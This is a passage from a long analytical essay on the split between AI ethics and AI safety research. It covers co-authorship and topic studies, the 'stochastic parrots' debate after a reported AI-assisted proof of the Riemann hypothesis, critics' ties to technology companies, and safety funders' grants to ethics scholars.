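| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% with shuffled labels |
| Safety–safety pairs within five steps | 23.6% | |
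| Ethics–ethics pairs within five steps | 15.0% | |

The method inflates the 83.1% figure, which makes it weaker evidence of two closed camps than it looks. An author's label comes from the author's own papers, and co-authors share some of those papers, so they tend to get the same label. Two people who only write together will always count as a collaboration within one field, whatever they write about. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between labels and shared papers.

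The list of safety keywords is also too broad. It includes "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and even "testing", so someone who studies how to stop users from getting a chatbot to swear may count as a safety researcher without having any opinion about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller class 51% of the regular authors in the network as mixed, meaning that they had used keywords from both lists, so the network does not look much like two closed camps. Every collaboration across the divide must include at least one mixed author, because a joint paper by an author with only safety keywords and one with only ethics keywords would have given at least one of them a keyword from the other list.

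Their other main finding is that a very small group connects the fields. According to their summary, 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, although the detailed results are for authors. When the labels are shuffled, the best-connected 5% still carry 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few prolific people link everyone to everyone else, as they do in most sciences. More surprisingly, two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be within five steps of each other than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are, so AI ethics is loosely connected even within itself.

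The fields are still more separate than we would expect by chance. But Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, and a wide gap justified that work better than a moderate one would have.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, rather than who works with whom. They took 1,770 papers from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES and 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of which came from the websites of laboratories and research groups. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

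Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. AI ethics studied software that manages workers, data collected without consent, and decisions that people can't appeal. AI safety studied systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven risks that both fields study, including unreliable benchmarks, malicious use, weak governance and models that nobody can interpret.

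Researchers in the two fields often have different goals when they work on the same problem. AI ethics scholars want a model's decisions to be explained so that someone it refused a loan can contest the refusal, while safety researchers want to look inside the model to prevent failures. A single reader of titles and abstracts could easily miss or exaggerate these differences. The language of the safety papers has also moved closer to that of the ethics papers over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be because researchers who write with chatbots have begun to sound alike.

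They describe four ways in which people handle the divide:

- radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side
- disengagement, in which they avoid the disagreement and say they just want to get on with the technical work
- compartmentalised coexistence, in which they share a conference but sit on separate panels
- critical bridging, in which they set out where they disagree and work together on problems they share

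Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging, but they acknowledge that confrontation can be useful when a compromise would only make a company look responsible. They did not analyze funding, but they suggest it may be one of the main causes of confrontation.

### What it costs to break ranks

The separation between AI ethics and AI safety probably makes it harder for a scholar to change sides. A sociologist in AI ethics who came to believe that extinction is likely would still depend on others in her field to review her papers and write references for her promotion, and some of them would feel that she had joined their opponents. She couldn't easily replace their support with support from AI safety, where few people would know her work. Her main skill might be running studies with the people a system affects, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from AI safety. She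 could avoid these problems by keeping her new opinion to herself, but other scholars would then overestimate how united their field is.

Roytburg and Miller refer to the "high social and professional cost" of crossing the divide, but they measured only the divide. Co-authorship data can't show how much researchers are penalized for crossing it, because two groups may rarely collaborate for other reasons. Chemists, for example, seldom write papers with historians, though nobody punishes those who do.

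Other evidence is suggestive. Bristow and colleagues report that companies have penalised some AI ethics researchers for raising problems, and that safety researchers describe social and professional punishment for raising theirs in good faith. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that confrontation crowds out people with mixed or uncertain views. In August, Bender (2026) promoted an issue of her newsletter about how to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. An undecided junior scholar who admires her may take that as a reason to keep quiet.

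However, critics do contradict one another in public. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that people who protest against "AI" as a single thing reinforce the companies' hype and power. This criticises much of their own side, but it is fairly safe dissent because it shares that side's view that corporate power is the problem. Narayanan took a bigger risk when he gave up the distraction claim, and he remains one of the best-known sceptics. But he still holds that AI is a normal technology, so his example doesn't show what would happen to a critic who abandoned the capability claim. Finding out would require following several scholars who did, and comparing their invitations, reviews and promotions before and after.

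### Is the distraction claim about status?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that people who call existential risk a distraction are really competing over the status of groups. In his view, people call a cause a distraction when its supporters are their rivals. He points out that newspapers have limited space, yet nobody asks people to stop talking about police incompetence because it distracts from police corruption. The same reformers usually care about both problems, so publicity for either one helps them. But it sounds natural to say that a war on drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, because the supporters of those two policies are political opponents.

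Anyone who takes existential risk from AI seriously implicitly concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first and most pessimistic writers on the subject, was right and that Gebru was wrong. Audiences will then trust Yudkowsky more on other matters and Gebru less. If Yudkowsky's circle cares less about bias than Gebru does, work on bias will suffer. Byrnes doesn't think anyone reasons this way explicitly. A critic who did could be acting unselfishly, since defending Gebru's standing would be a way to defend the people she speaks for.

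One objection to his argument changes the police example so that the newspapers are full of stories about demons possessing police officers. A campaigner against corruption, asked about the demons, may well call them a distraction from a real problem because they don't exist, and status would have little to do with it. If critics see superintelligence in the same way, their claim that it is a distraction follows from their view of what AI can do, and the real disagreement is about evidence.

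Byrnes replied that people tend to be gentle with allies who believe strange things. A campaigner who saw the demon hunters as friends would welcome their distrust of the police and steer them towards the issue of corruption. Critics rarely treat people who fear extinction so kindly, and he thinks rivalry explains why. But critics may also be hostile because they think the other side does harm. Many blame people who feared superintelligence for helping to start OpenAI, and people don't have to be gentle with a group they think made the problem worse.

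The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the disagreement is about evidence, critics would take a catastrophe seriously once somebody documents how it could happen. Gebru does this when she says a military AI's mistakes could start a war that endangers everyone. Critics would react to who is speaking if the disagreement is about status. Gebru's refusal to give any credence to people who come out of AI companies fits that prediction, although she is willing to look at their data and code.

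Different standards of evidence also can't fully explain confident dismissal. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics scholars object when safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophes without data. But data too poor to support a forecast of 10% can't support a forecast of zero either, so the cautious conclusion would be that nobody knows. Calling the risk a "ghost story", as Whittaker does, is much more confident than that.

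Status and evidence are hard to separate because the fields compete over what counts as evidence. Forecasters gain standing if officials accept probability estimates, while researchers who interview warehouse workers gain standing if officials accept only documented harm. To help separate the two, researchers could show AI ethics scholars a warning about catastrophe, telling half of them that it came from a safety laboratory and half that it came from a group of sociologists. If the scholars found the warning much more convincing when it was attributed to sociologists, Byrnes would have good support. For now, his argument explains why the critics are hostile better than it explains why they don't believe the warnings.

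### What "stochastic parrots" meant

A scholar's past statements can also make it harder for them to change their mind. Few phrases in the dispute are as closely tied to particular people as "stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper presented at FAccT.

Much of the paper concerns other dangers of ever larger language models: the energy they use, training data too vast to document, and the prejudices they absorb from it. One example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also warns researchers that pursuing high scores with large models takes effort away from other approaches to language.

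The phrase "stochastic parrot" stands for a narrower thesis about form and meaning, which Bender explained on KQED. Developers train a language model to predict strings of text, and Bender and colleagues describe it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to what they mean.

They supported this with two arguments. The theoretical one is that a language pairs forms with meanings, and nobody can learn the pairing from the forms alone. The empirical one is that models had done well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues in the questions, as other researchers had shown by removing the clues.

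Bender and colleagues did not deny that models were getting impressive results. They wrote that a large model might handle linguistic form well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. But they said language models succeed only in tasks that can be approached by manipulating form.

Bender (2024) later went further in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College on 12 November 2024, where she urged her audience not to use language models for information at all. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers to questions. She may have meant only that models are designed to produce likely text rather than true text, but the comparison is also a claim about reliability,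 which evidence could refute.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

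Aaronson (2026) mocked the phrase "stochastic parrots" in the title of his announcement, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many people on social media missed the irony and scolded him for insulting language models that had just proved the hypothesis. They took the phrase as an insult that only an ignorant person would use, which shows how much standing the scholars who coined it could lose.

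The proof affects some of their claims more than others, and it barely affects the theoretical argument about form and meaning. Lean checks whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of what a prime number is. A defender of the 2021 paper can consistently say that the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be a task that a machine can approach by manipulating form. But that defence gives no reassurance about catastrophic risk, since designing a pathogen may turn out to be such a task too.

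The empirical argument is now much weaker. Accidental clues can help a model pass a multiple-choice test, but nobody had a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy, and Lean rejects a step that merely looks right. The comparison with a Magic 8 Ball is the weakest, because although Claude could try again whenever Lean rejected a step, random answers would never have produced a proof in any amount of time people could wait.

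Critics who have staked their reputations on the limits of AI now have an incentive either to defend their claims or to shift from discussing what AI can do to discussing who controls it. Defending their claims protects their reputations only while other people find the defence plausible. Claims about power are safer because no proof or test score can refute them.

There is good evidence that these scholars feel a pull to defend their earlier positions. In March 2026 Bender and Hanna published an article in the Italian newspaper Linkiesta, which Bender lists in *Media* under a title that means "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so". In October, Gebru was still saying that companies had added nothing since GPT-3 that changed the underlying mechanism. That overlooks a good deal, since companies now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems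 whose answers a computer can check, which goes beyond predicting text. But Bender and Gebru had said similar things for years, when the evidence for those claims was better, so their consistency could reflect conviction as easily as pride.

Marcus isn't an AI ethics scholar, but he has built much of his public career on the weaknesses of language models. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the proof came out, Marcus (2026) conceded that the result was "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that Claude could not have managed it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that it did not mean human-level general intelligence had arrived. He may be right about the guidance, but his standard has moved a long way, from whether a model can reason reliably to whether it can prove the Riemann hypothesis without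 help.

Bender's writing may be a less obvious example of the move towards power than it first seems. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopaedic article from January, describes the term as a marketing device from the moment its inventors put it in a grant proposal, and traces how people have used it to allocate resources. On the day of the proof, The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026) reported her warning that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks while workers and public services already faced real harm. Anthropic's stock market debut prompted that warning, which was unrelated to prime numbers.

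Bender's claims about power don't look like a retreat from her claims about capability, because she has made both for at least five years. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" already asked in 2021 whose views dominate the training data and whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer the environmental harm from English-language models. If she now made only the claims about power, that would suggest a retreat, and it would be a more honest one if she also withdrew her comparison of language models to a Magic 8 Ball.

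Mathematicians provide a clearer case of the shift. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out within a day of Alpöge's announcement. It asserts that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct. It also argues that AI companies value technical validity above understanding, that nobody can take responsibility for such a document, and that the companies need democratic oversight. The assertion about correctness was out of date almost at once, but the arguments about responsibility and oversight are as strong as before. An association that wanted to protect its standing would lead with them next time.

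Philosophers have also returned to the question of what a proof is. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, so Claude's 17 million lines don't qualify. This is a very pure case of boundary work, since the definition reserves the most prestigious activity in mathematics for humans. The argument could still be right, and it deserves an answer whoever benefits from it. Philosophers raised much the same objection after 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

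People who warned of catastrophe gained standing from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Yudkowsky said that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI better at any task with testable results, including improving AI itself. He has as much reputation at stake in his predictions as Bender has in hers, and a proof about prime numbers is only indirect evidence that AI will kill anyone.

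Critics who shift their focus from AI's capabilities to the power of AI companies don't necessarily move away from catastrophic risk. The mathematicians' statement warns that the scientific power of AI companies enables other kinds of power that can "directly threaten human lives", and that their uncontrolled growth endangers society as a whole. Once critics accept that AI is powerful, they lose the main reason for thinking a catastrophe impossible, and their continued belief that AI companies answer to nobody is one of the main reasons to fear one.

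## Reading a critic's ties to technology companies

Some of the scholars who accuse AI companies of being unaccountable have worked for those companies or taken their grants. Many more present papers at a conference the companies help fund. It is often hard to tell which position on catastrophic risk would suit a company, although readers tend to assume that a scholar with such a tie will take that position.

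### Where each tie appears

Most ties leave a trace somewhere, though seldom all in one place.

| Tie | Where to look | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Affiliation on a paper, staff pages | Consulting and part-time work |
| Research grant | Acknowledgements, CV, the company's list of awards | Informal gifts |
| Student fellowship | CV | Any mention in later papers |
| Conference sponsorship | The conference's website | How much each company paid |
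| Data or computing | Methods section, acknowledgements | Private access and free credits |
| Past employment | CV, professional profiles | Shares the person still owns |

Researchers often fail to declare company money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that a search of OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged funding from Facebook or Meta. Elsewhere, some authors disclosed industry funding but declared no competing interests. The researchers who noticed this guess that these authors consider the money irrelevant to their work.

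Peer reviewers may know even less than readers about who funded a paper. In its 2026 call for papers, FAccT told authors to remove statements of competing interests from their submissions because these could reveal who wrote the paper.

Access to data is the hardest tie to see. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that a company can study its own users in ways that outside scientists ethically cannot, so nobody can replicate the results. A scholar who hopes to see that data has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never gives them money.

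### A count at four universities

A much-quoted 2020 figure on company funding comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of the tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They counted professors as AI ethics faculty if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI since January 2015.

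| Professors | Grant or award from a company: yes / no / unknown | Any financial tie: yes / no / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 / 72 / 118 | 125 / 23 / 119 |
| Working on AI | 48 / 35 / 52 | 75 / 10 / 50 |
| AI ethics | 19 / 14 / 16 | 32 / 1 / 16 |

Of the 33 AI ethics professors with known funding, 19 (58%) had received money directly from one of the companies at some point in their careers. The number rises to 32 (97%) when the count also includes company jobs, consulting, internships and fellowships during a professor's own training.

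Thirty-three people are too few for a precise percentage. Even if they were a random sample of AI ethics professors, the true share with direct funding could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 73%. The sample was not random, since all 33 taught at elite universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the result to academics in general.

Another 16 AI ethics professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. If none of them had taken company grants, the share would fall to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%. The same calculation puts the wider count between 65% and 98%. The published 97% is probably too high, because one internship on a CV is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a fairly complete record.

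Companies do not seem to have singled out ethics. Among all professors working on AI whose funding is known, 58% had received company grants, the same share as in AI ethics. The companies may have been paying for AI research in general, some of which happened to concern ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not record what anyone thought about catastrophic risk, and they looked only at computer scientists, so their count excludes linguists such as Bender and sociologists such as Hanna. They say they compared technology companies with tobacco companies partly to provoke a gut reaction, and they do not claim that the companies meant to distort research. Mohamed Abdalla would himself have been counted as having ties to technology companies, since he had been an intern at Google.

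Newer work has not replaced these numbers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which studies AI papers in general, cites an earlier finding that 59% of ethics papers in "top AI journals" had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. That figure appears to come from Abdalla and Abdalla, who found such ties in 10 of 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*. If so, it describes a small set of commentaries in two general science journals, not the whole field.

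### Institutes that began close to the industry

Microsoft helped to start Data & Society, one of the best-known critical institutes. Microsoft Corporation and Microsoft Research are the only donors the institute lists for 2013, the first year on its list. Its founder, danah boyd, worked at Microsoft Research at the time. Microsoft appears again in 2014, 2016 and 2017, but not in later years. In 2024 the only technology company named is IBM, through an ethics laboratory it shares with the University of Notre Dame.

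Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, when Crawford worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. The institute was part of New York University, and its supporters included Luminate, a foundation funded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. AI Now has refused all corporate donations since mid-2022. It also promises that no funders, including corporate funders "past or present", will dictate its research, which suggests that it once had corporate funders.

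AI Now was already refusing corporate money when the dispute over extinction risk became public in 2023, so its staff have had no corporate donor to please during it. But the rule applies to the institute's income, not to its staff's past employment, and it shouldn't be extended to that, because someone who has worked at Google knows things about the company that an outsider doesn't.

The Partnership on AI started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Companies that join as partners still contribute annually. To limit their influence, the Partnership does not let them earmark their main contributions for particular projects, and it gives nonprofits as many board seats as companies. The human rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in 2020, having found no sign that it changed how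 the companies behaved.

Company money can also reach a critic through such an intermediary. The Partnership donated to Data & Society in 2018, when the institute's donor list included no large technology company.

### Who pays for FAccT

FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, and the workshop that preceded it have both depended on technology companies for funding. Google and Microsoft were the workshop's only corporate sponsors in 2016. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) gives an unusually detailed account of the 2022 conference's funding. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate gave $75,000 each, and smaller donors brought the total to $365,000. Companies provided $260,000 of this, or 71%, enough to cover about a third of the conference's costs.

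FAccT's sponsors cannot choose papers or speakers, or decide how the conference spends their money. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, $75,000 buys thanks from the stage, a large logo, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. The contact details may matter most, since a company can use them to recruit. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at DeepMind has a reason to be tactful about DeepMind, even though sponsors cannot choose papers.

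FAccT attendees began to protest after Google forced out Gebru and then fired Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team with her. In 2021 the conference suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told Times Higher Education that the pause was "in the best interests of the community" (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*). But VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* noted that DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, was also a sponsor. In a survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), some members worried about industry's influence, and one wanted to limit corporate researchers' role in organising the conference. Others hoped FAccT could find a way for industry researchers to contribute.

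In 2022 FAccT's steering committee voted to reject both Google and Meta as sponsors. Eighteen of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, and seven of them were at Microsoft. Corporate ties on the committee therefore didn't guarantee that it would accept corporate sponsors, though a Microsoft employee also has a conflict of interest when voting on Google, a competitor. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed barring members from votes on their employers, their funders and those companies' direct competitors. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, and the review acknowledges his conflict.

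The review also gives reasons to accept corporate money. It works as a tax on the companies that cause many of the problems FAccT studies, and it pays for people who could not otherwise attend. If the conference refused it, it would have to turn to foundations, which often invest in the same companies, and compete for funding with campaign groups that have fewer other sources.

Meta was back by 2025, when ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) thanked it along with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The podcast Computer Says Maybe reported that an attendee at FAccT's open meeting that year asked why the conference took money from military contractors. Hanna told the podcast that people at FAccT might be fighting each other elsewhere, since it brings together Microsoft and Google staff and activists who want to stop those companies' military work.

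The conference's 2026 call for papers welcomes "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" but excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns". This exclusion could discourage work on catastrophic risk, because a reviewer who doubts that people could lose control of AI might reject a paper on the subject. The rule more likely reflects the field's own preference for documented harm than the sponsors' influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ people to study loss of control.

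No one knows whether sponsorship affects what FAccT's scholars conclude. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) found little research on the pattern of such sponsorship in any discipline, and even less on its effects.

### What a company would want a critic to say

A company has several interests, and the same remark by a critic can help one of them and harm another.

| What the company wants | What it would like to hear | What it would dislike |
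|---|---|---|
| No new laws on advanced models | Catastrophe is a fantasy | Advanced models need licences or a pause |
| A reputation as the careful developer | The danger is real and this company takes it seriously | The company's warnings are marketing |
| Customers who trust its products | The model is reliable | The model does not understand what it writes |
| No lawsuits over present harms | Bias is a fault that engineers can fix | Regulators should enforce existing law |

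The capability claim helps a company that is fighting regulation, but it also implies that the company's product is worse than advertised, so the company would have reasons both for and against paying someone to make it. The hype claim has almost no benefit for the company accused of hype. The priority claim could cost a company the most, because it directs regulators to products already on sale.

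A company may also pay for criticism of its rivals. In 2017 a campaign group published a report on Google's funding of academics. Google dismissed it because the group had received funding from Oracle, which had a commercial interest in hurting Google. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that Google's objection relied on the principle that a funder's interests can distort research, which Google disputed when it was the funder.

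Companies also differ in their public positions on catastrophe. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown, so an employee of any of these companies who calls the risk a myth contradicts the head of that company. But the voluntary standards signed at the White House restrict companies less than a law would. A critic who persuaded Congress that catastrophic risk requires no law might therefore help these companies avoid tighter restrictions while contradicting their public statements.

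Senior people at technology companies disagreed about extinction risk in 2023, even within the same company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed that year's statement on extinction. A few weeks later, Agüera y Arcas of Google co-wrote the essay that called the risk an illusion. A scholar with a Google grant could therefore have agreed with a senior person at Google by either accepting or dismissing the risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spent much of that year ridiculing the idea.

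### Gebru and Google

Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is the best-documented case of how a company reacted to a critic it employed. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the "stochastic parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more open. She said she would otherwise leave once her team was stable. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer, objected to the email and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

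Google says Gebru resigned, while she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper fell short of the company's standards, partly because it ignored recent work on reducing the energy that models use, and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Gebru blamed censorship, racism and sexism. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which weakens Dean's case about quality. Missing citations also usually lead to a revision rather than an author's departure.

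The paper may not have been the only cause. Gebru had argued with managers for two years about how Google treated women and Black employees, and she told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the result was "just about this paper". But other Google researchers without that history also met resistance. Nicholas Carlini complained that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in another paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology. One employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the company's main sources of income.

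Google objected to criticism of a technology it was putting into its search engine. Gebru said one internal complaint about her paper was that it made language models look too bad. None of the objections concerned extinction. An employee who wanted to avoid conflict at Google in 2020 had a reason to soften criticism of its products, but no obvious reason to deny that AI could cause a catastrophe.

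Companies vary in how they treat such research. While Gebru worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini published evidence that Microsoft's software for guessing gender from a photograph often failed on Black women. A product manager questioned her about the study, but nobody tried to stop it, and her lab posted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Simonite attributes this to Microsoft's habit of keeping its research division fairly separate from the business.

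Gebru is very unlikely to have got her view of existential risk from Microsoft or Google, because she stated it before she joined either company. After the main AI research conference in 2016, she wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world". She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. She joined Microsoft the following summer and Google in 2018. She also later recalled questioning Musk about the subject in 2015, but the Facebook post is better evidence because it was written at the time. Her view of machine takeover has barely changed since that post, while her income has come from Microsoft, from Google and, at DAIR, largely from foundations.

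Her view of the companies has changed more. Shortly after leaving Google, she told MIT Technology Review that companies could still host ethics research if researchers had better legal protection. By October 2026, she gave no credence to anything said by people who come out of AI companies. Her treatment at Google is an obvious possible reason, and the companies' conduct over the next six years may be another. That treatment could have made her more willing to believe the hype claim without affecting what she thinks AI can do.

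The break with Google also raised her standing. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in her support. A public quarrel with an employer can benefit a critic more than the job did, so a former tie may give a critic as strong an incentive to oppose a company as a current tie would to support it.

### Other critics with company ties

Whittaker also left Google after a conflict, hers in 2019 over AI ethics and a Pentagon contract. She later called existential risk a ghost story. Agüera y Arcas reached a similar, though milder, conclusion while working for Google. Neither loyalty to Google nor resentment of it could explain both views. They differ much more about the company itself. When Google forced out Gebru, Whittaker said its message to critical researchers was "We're not going to tolerate it." Two people prove little, but their ties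 to Google fit their attitudes to the company better than their opinions on extinction risk.

When a scholar's opinion does match a funder's, it matters whether the opinion or the funding came first. Abdalla and Abdalla repeat press reports that companies funded some academics who had already taken positions the industry liked, and that these academics then published more work with similar views without disclosing the money. If the reports are right, the failure to disclose was serious, but the companies were selecting people who already agreed with them.

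Some scholars have refused money that would have tied them to a technology company. Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects at the University of Western Ontario, applied for a Google grant in December 2020 because he admired the company's ethical AI team. He turned down the $60,000 in protest at how Google had treated that team. Stark and Michael Madaio of Google Research were two of FAccT's four programme chairs for 2026. A list of the chairs' company ties would include Madaio's salary but not the grant Stark refused.

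## Finding the incentives that push critics toward accepting the risk

An AI ethics scholar can also gain by giving catastrophic risk some weight or by presenting existing work as safety research. Safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, several governments have institutes with money for AI safety or security, and AI companies hire people to study how their models affect society. A critic who keeps calling the risk a fantasy gives up any of these grants or jobs they could otherwise have got. Funders' calls for proposals and grant lists show roughly how much that was, because they show who judges the applications and what applicants must assume.

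### A safety funder's money for fairness

The most direct invitation to critics comes from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which added a Fairness track to its grant round in 2024. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a society as fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". The organisers created the track because they think fairness has come to look like a partisan value, and they wanted judges who believe in it. They also cite experts' warnings of extinction and describe fairness as a stepping-stone to reducing future risks.

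The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for a 2026 funding track on how AI could "empower the disempowered." The track's judges recommended $8.02 million, according to Manifund.

That money did not necessarily go to research on fairness, because each track is a panel of judges that may support any eligible application. The table shows how much this mattered in the 2025 round. It lists every recipient of at least $100,000 from the fairness panel, and is drawn from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

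| Recipient | Work | From the fairness panel | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy for advanced AI | $318,000 | $756,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Democratic decisions about AI | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | Fairness and AI's social effects | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| FAR AI | Technical safety research | $170,000 | $919,000 |
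| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Policy for advanced AI | $154,000 | $311,000 |
| BERI-CLTC Collaboration | Long-term cybersecurity | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | Technical standards | $131,000 | $328,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Fitting AI to human values | $116,000 | $149,000 |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | Secure, widely shared AI | $111,000 | $325,000 |
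| Twelve smaller recipients | Mostly safety and policy groups | $290,000 | $4,433,000 |

Only Wang's laboratory clearly works on AI ethics, though research on democratic control comes close. Wang's laboratory got about 9% of the panel's $1.8 million. If the 2026 panel divided its $8 million in the same way, laboratories like Wang's would have received about $760,000. The fund changes its judges every round, so the real figure could be very different.

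The track still mattered a good deal to Wang's laboratory, because neither of the other panels recommended any funding for the lab. An ethics scholar can therefore win safety money that would not exist without the track, but the amount is far smaller than the headline figure.

Some relabelling seems to go in the opposite direction. Applicants choose whether to flag an application for the fairness judges. In 2025, flagged applications received 42% of the recommended money, but the fairness judges were responsible for only 5%. Many of the groups that flagged their applications were probably safety organisations that saw no harm in asking another panel.

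Applicants don't have to say that extinction is likely. But to be sure of consideration, they first need a small advance grant. Tallinn or an adviser chose the people who approve these grants, and those people weigh Tallinn's priorities, which include liability laws and labelling requirements. Many critics also want these, so a scholar of accountability could apply without pretending to hold different views. A scholar who has written about the damage data centres do would have a harder time. In its 2026 call on climate change, the fund described AI's current effect on the environment as "tiny on a global scale".

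### Other calls that ethics scholars could answer

In October 2026 another safety funder, Astralis Foundation, closed a call for applications that suited social scientists well. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, with most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis invited researchers and writers as well as engineers, and said a first application should take less than an hour. A scholar of technology and global inequality could have applied, but would have had to write as though AI were about to transform the world, because Astralis based the call on that assumption.

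Humanity AI's open call that autumn was the same size, but it accepted only American nonprofits and excluded projects that were mainly research. A scholar who worked outside the United States, or who just wanted to write papers, had a better chance with the safety funder.

The OpenAI Foundation's Civil Society and Philanthropy programme has so far paid mostly for the use of AI rather than for AI ethics. Its $50 million for 163 American nonprofits averages about $307,000 each, and the recipients the foundation describes include a jazz workshop that wants a searchable concert archive and a group building tools for renters facing eviction. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces another $60 million from the same team for weather and crop-disease forecasts. These grants reward people who find AI useful, which has little to do with whether they think AI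 could kill everyone.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety funding comes closer to ethics, because the programme described in *Resilience in the age of AI* includes AI's impact on young people. The company OpenAI, a separate funder, likewise filed *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), its announcement of $5 million for outside research on teenagers, under "Safety". Because of the funder's label, a psychologist who takes one of these grants may be counted as a safety researcher without having said anything about catastrophe.

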